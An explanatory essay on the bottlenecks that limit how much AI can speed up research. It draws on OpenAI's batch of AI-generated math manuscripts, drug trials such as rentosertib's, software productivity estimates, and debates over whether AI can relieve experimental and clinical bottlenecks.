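Mathematical research needs little except thinking, so AI could do nearly all of it, and the limit on how much AI speeds it up could be very high. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had worked on about 4,000 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company sorted the results into 372 groups. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the results solve open problems or make substantial progress on them, and almost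 all came from one prompt to a single AI agent.

The model therefore succeeded on roughly one problem in eleven. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took about three hours of computing on average. If the failed attempts took as long, the whole project used about 12,000 hours of computing. But the problems could be attempted at the same time, so with enough computers OpenAI could have finished in an afternoon.

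In mathematics, people still have work to do after an AI model finds a solution. In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, whose solutions took about $2,000 of computing in total to find. People then worked with the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts. The computing averaged about $200 a problem, so even a few hours of a mathematician's time could cost more than finding the solution.

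Checking arguments also takes time. For the August results, OpenAI had the model translate each argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Without a translation, a mathematician has to read the argument line by line. The 4,000 problems came from a stock that mathematicians had built up over many years. If AI works through that stock quickly, choosing worthwhile new questions could become the slow step.

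Medicine is at the other extreme. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, but only trials in people can show whether it works. Doctors have to see how patients' lungs change over time, and more computing can't speed that up.

Agrawal and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that designing one drug takes ten years on average and that AI might cut this to months or even weeks. Suppose finding the drug takes three of those years and testing it takes seven. If AI made finding the drug instant, a new drug would still take seven years, which is only 1.4 times as fast.

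The number of new drugs per year could rise by much more. If AI produced ten times as many promising compounds, companies could test them at the same time, provided they had enough money, doctors and patients. AI could also choose better compounds. If one tested drug in ten now succeeds and AI raised that to three in ten, the same number of trials would yield three times as many medicines. There is little evidence on this so far because hardly any drugs from generative AI have reached the last stage of testing.

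Slow trials delay progress but don't necessarily slow it forever. The delay matters most for claims about a single decade, because a drug that AI designs in year six of a ten-year boom will not reach patients before the boom ends.

Writing software doesn't require a laboratory, but someone still has to decide what the program should do, test it, approve it and persuade people to use it. So faster coding won't necessarily bring a matching rise in finished programs.

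Suppose AI made coding 2.8 times as productive, everything else stayed the same and software releases rose by only 30 per cent. Those figures alone are not enough to determine σ. They are consistent with coding having been a quarter of the work and σ being 1, but also with coding having been 36 per cent of the work and σ being 0.5. With unlimited AI coding, releases could rise without limit in the first case, but only by another 20 per cent or so in the second unless programmers moved to other tasks. Some of the extra code might also lead to releases later, or might never be worth releasing.

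### Whether the slow steps can speed up

All these ceilings take AI's share of tasks as fixed. One objection is that AI will work on the bottlenecks too. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) criticises Jones and Tonetti's model for letting each new idea improve every task according to a fixed pattern. He argues that in reality firms would have strong reasons to aim research at whatever was holding them back. He also suggests treating AI systems as digital workers whose numbers can grow, which would relieve the shortage of human labour.

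But firms had the same reasons to remove bottlenecks in the past. Jones and Tonetti's figures imply that American businesses automated about 1.7 per cent of their remaining human tasks each year from 1950 to 2023, and that rate already includes their efforts to remove bottlenecks. AI would have to raise it a great deal. It might, since one general system can learn many tasks, unlike a single-purpose machine such as a combine harvester. Coey gives reasons to expect a change but no measurements of one, and he accepts that critics should build a better model.

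AI might replace some experiments with simulations. AlphaFold is the best evidence for this, because it predicts protein shapes that scientists otherwise have to work out in the laboratory. GNoME, another system from Google DeepMind, proposed about ten times as many stable materials as people had known before. But somebody still has to make each proposed material and test whether it is useful, so GNoME may have lengthened the queue for experiments. Simulations also need training data, which usually come from earlier experiments.

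AI could run the laboratories as well. Machines already do a lot of this work, and Aghion and colleagues list carrying out experiments and sequencing genomes among the research tasks that have benefited from automation. But Benjamin Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's observation that computers transformed key tasks in particle physics, yet people still do a large share of the important ones, partly because new tools can create new human tasks. Inference Magazine expects the number of experiments that laboratories can carry out to limit progress in chips, robotics and medicine. Even if robots work all night, experiments that depend on growing cells will still take time.

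Trials may have the most room for improvement, although the best evidence for this has little to do with AI. In 2020 the first Covid-19 vaccines went from first tests in people to emergency authorisation in less than a year. Companies overlapped steps they would normally have run one after another, and governments covered much of the financial risk. The disease was also spreading so fast that researchers could soon see whether vaccinated people caught it less often.

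Lung scarring develops much more slowly. To shorten a trial like rentosertib's, researchers would need an early sign, such as a change in the blood, that reliably predicts how patients will be doing years later. AI could search medical records for one, but doctors would first have to follow patients long enough to check the prediction.
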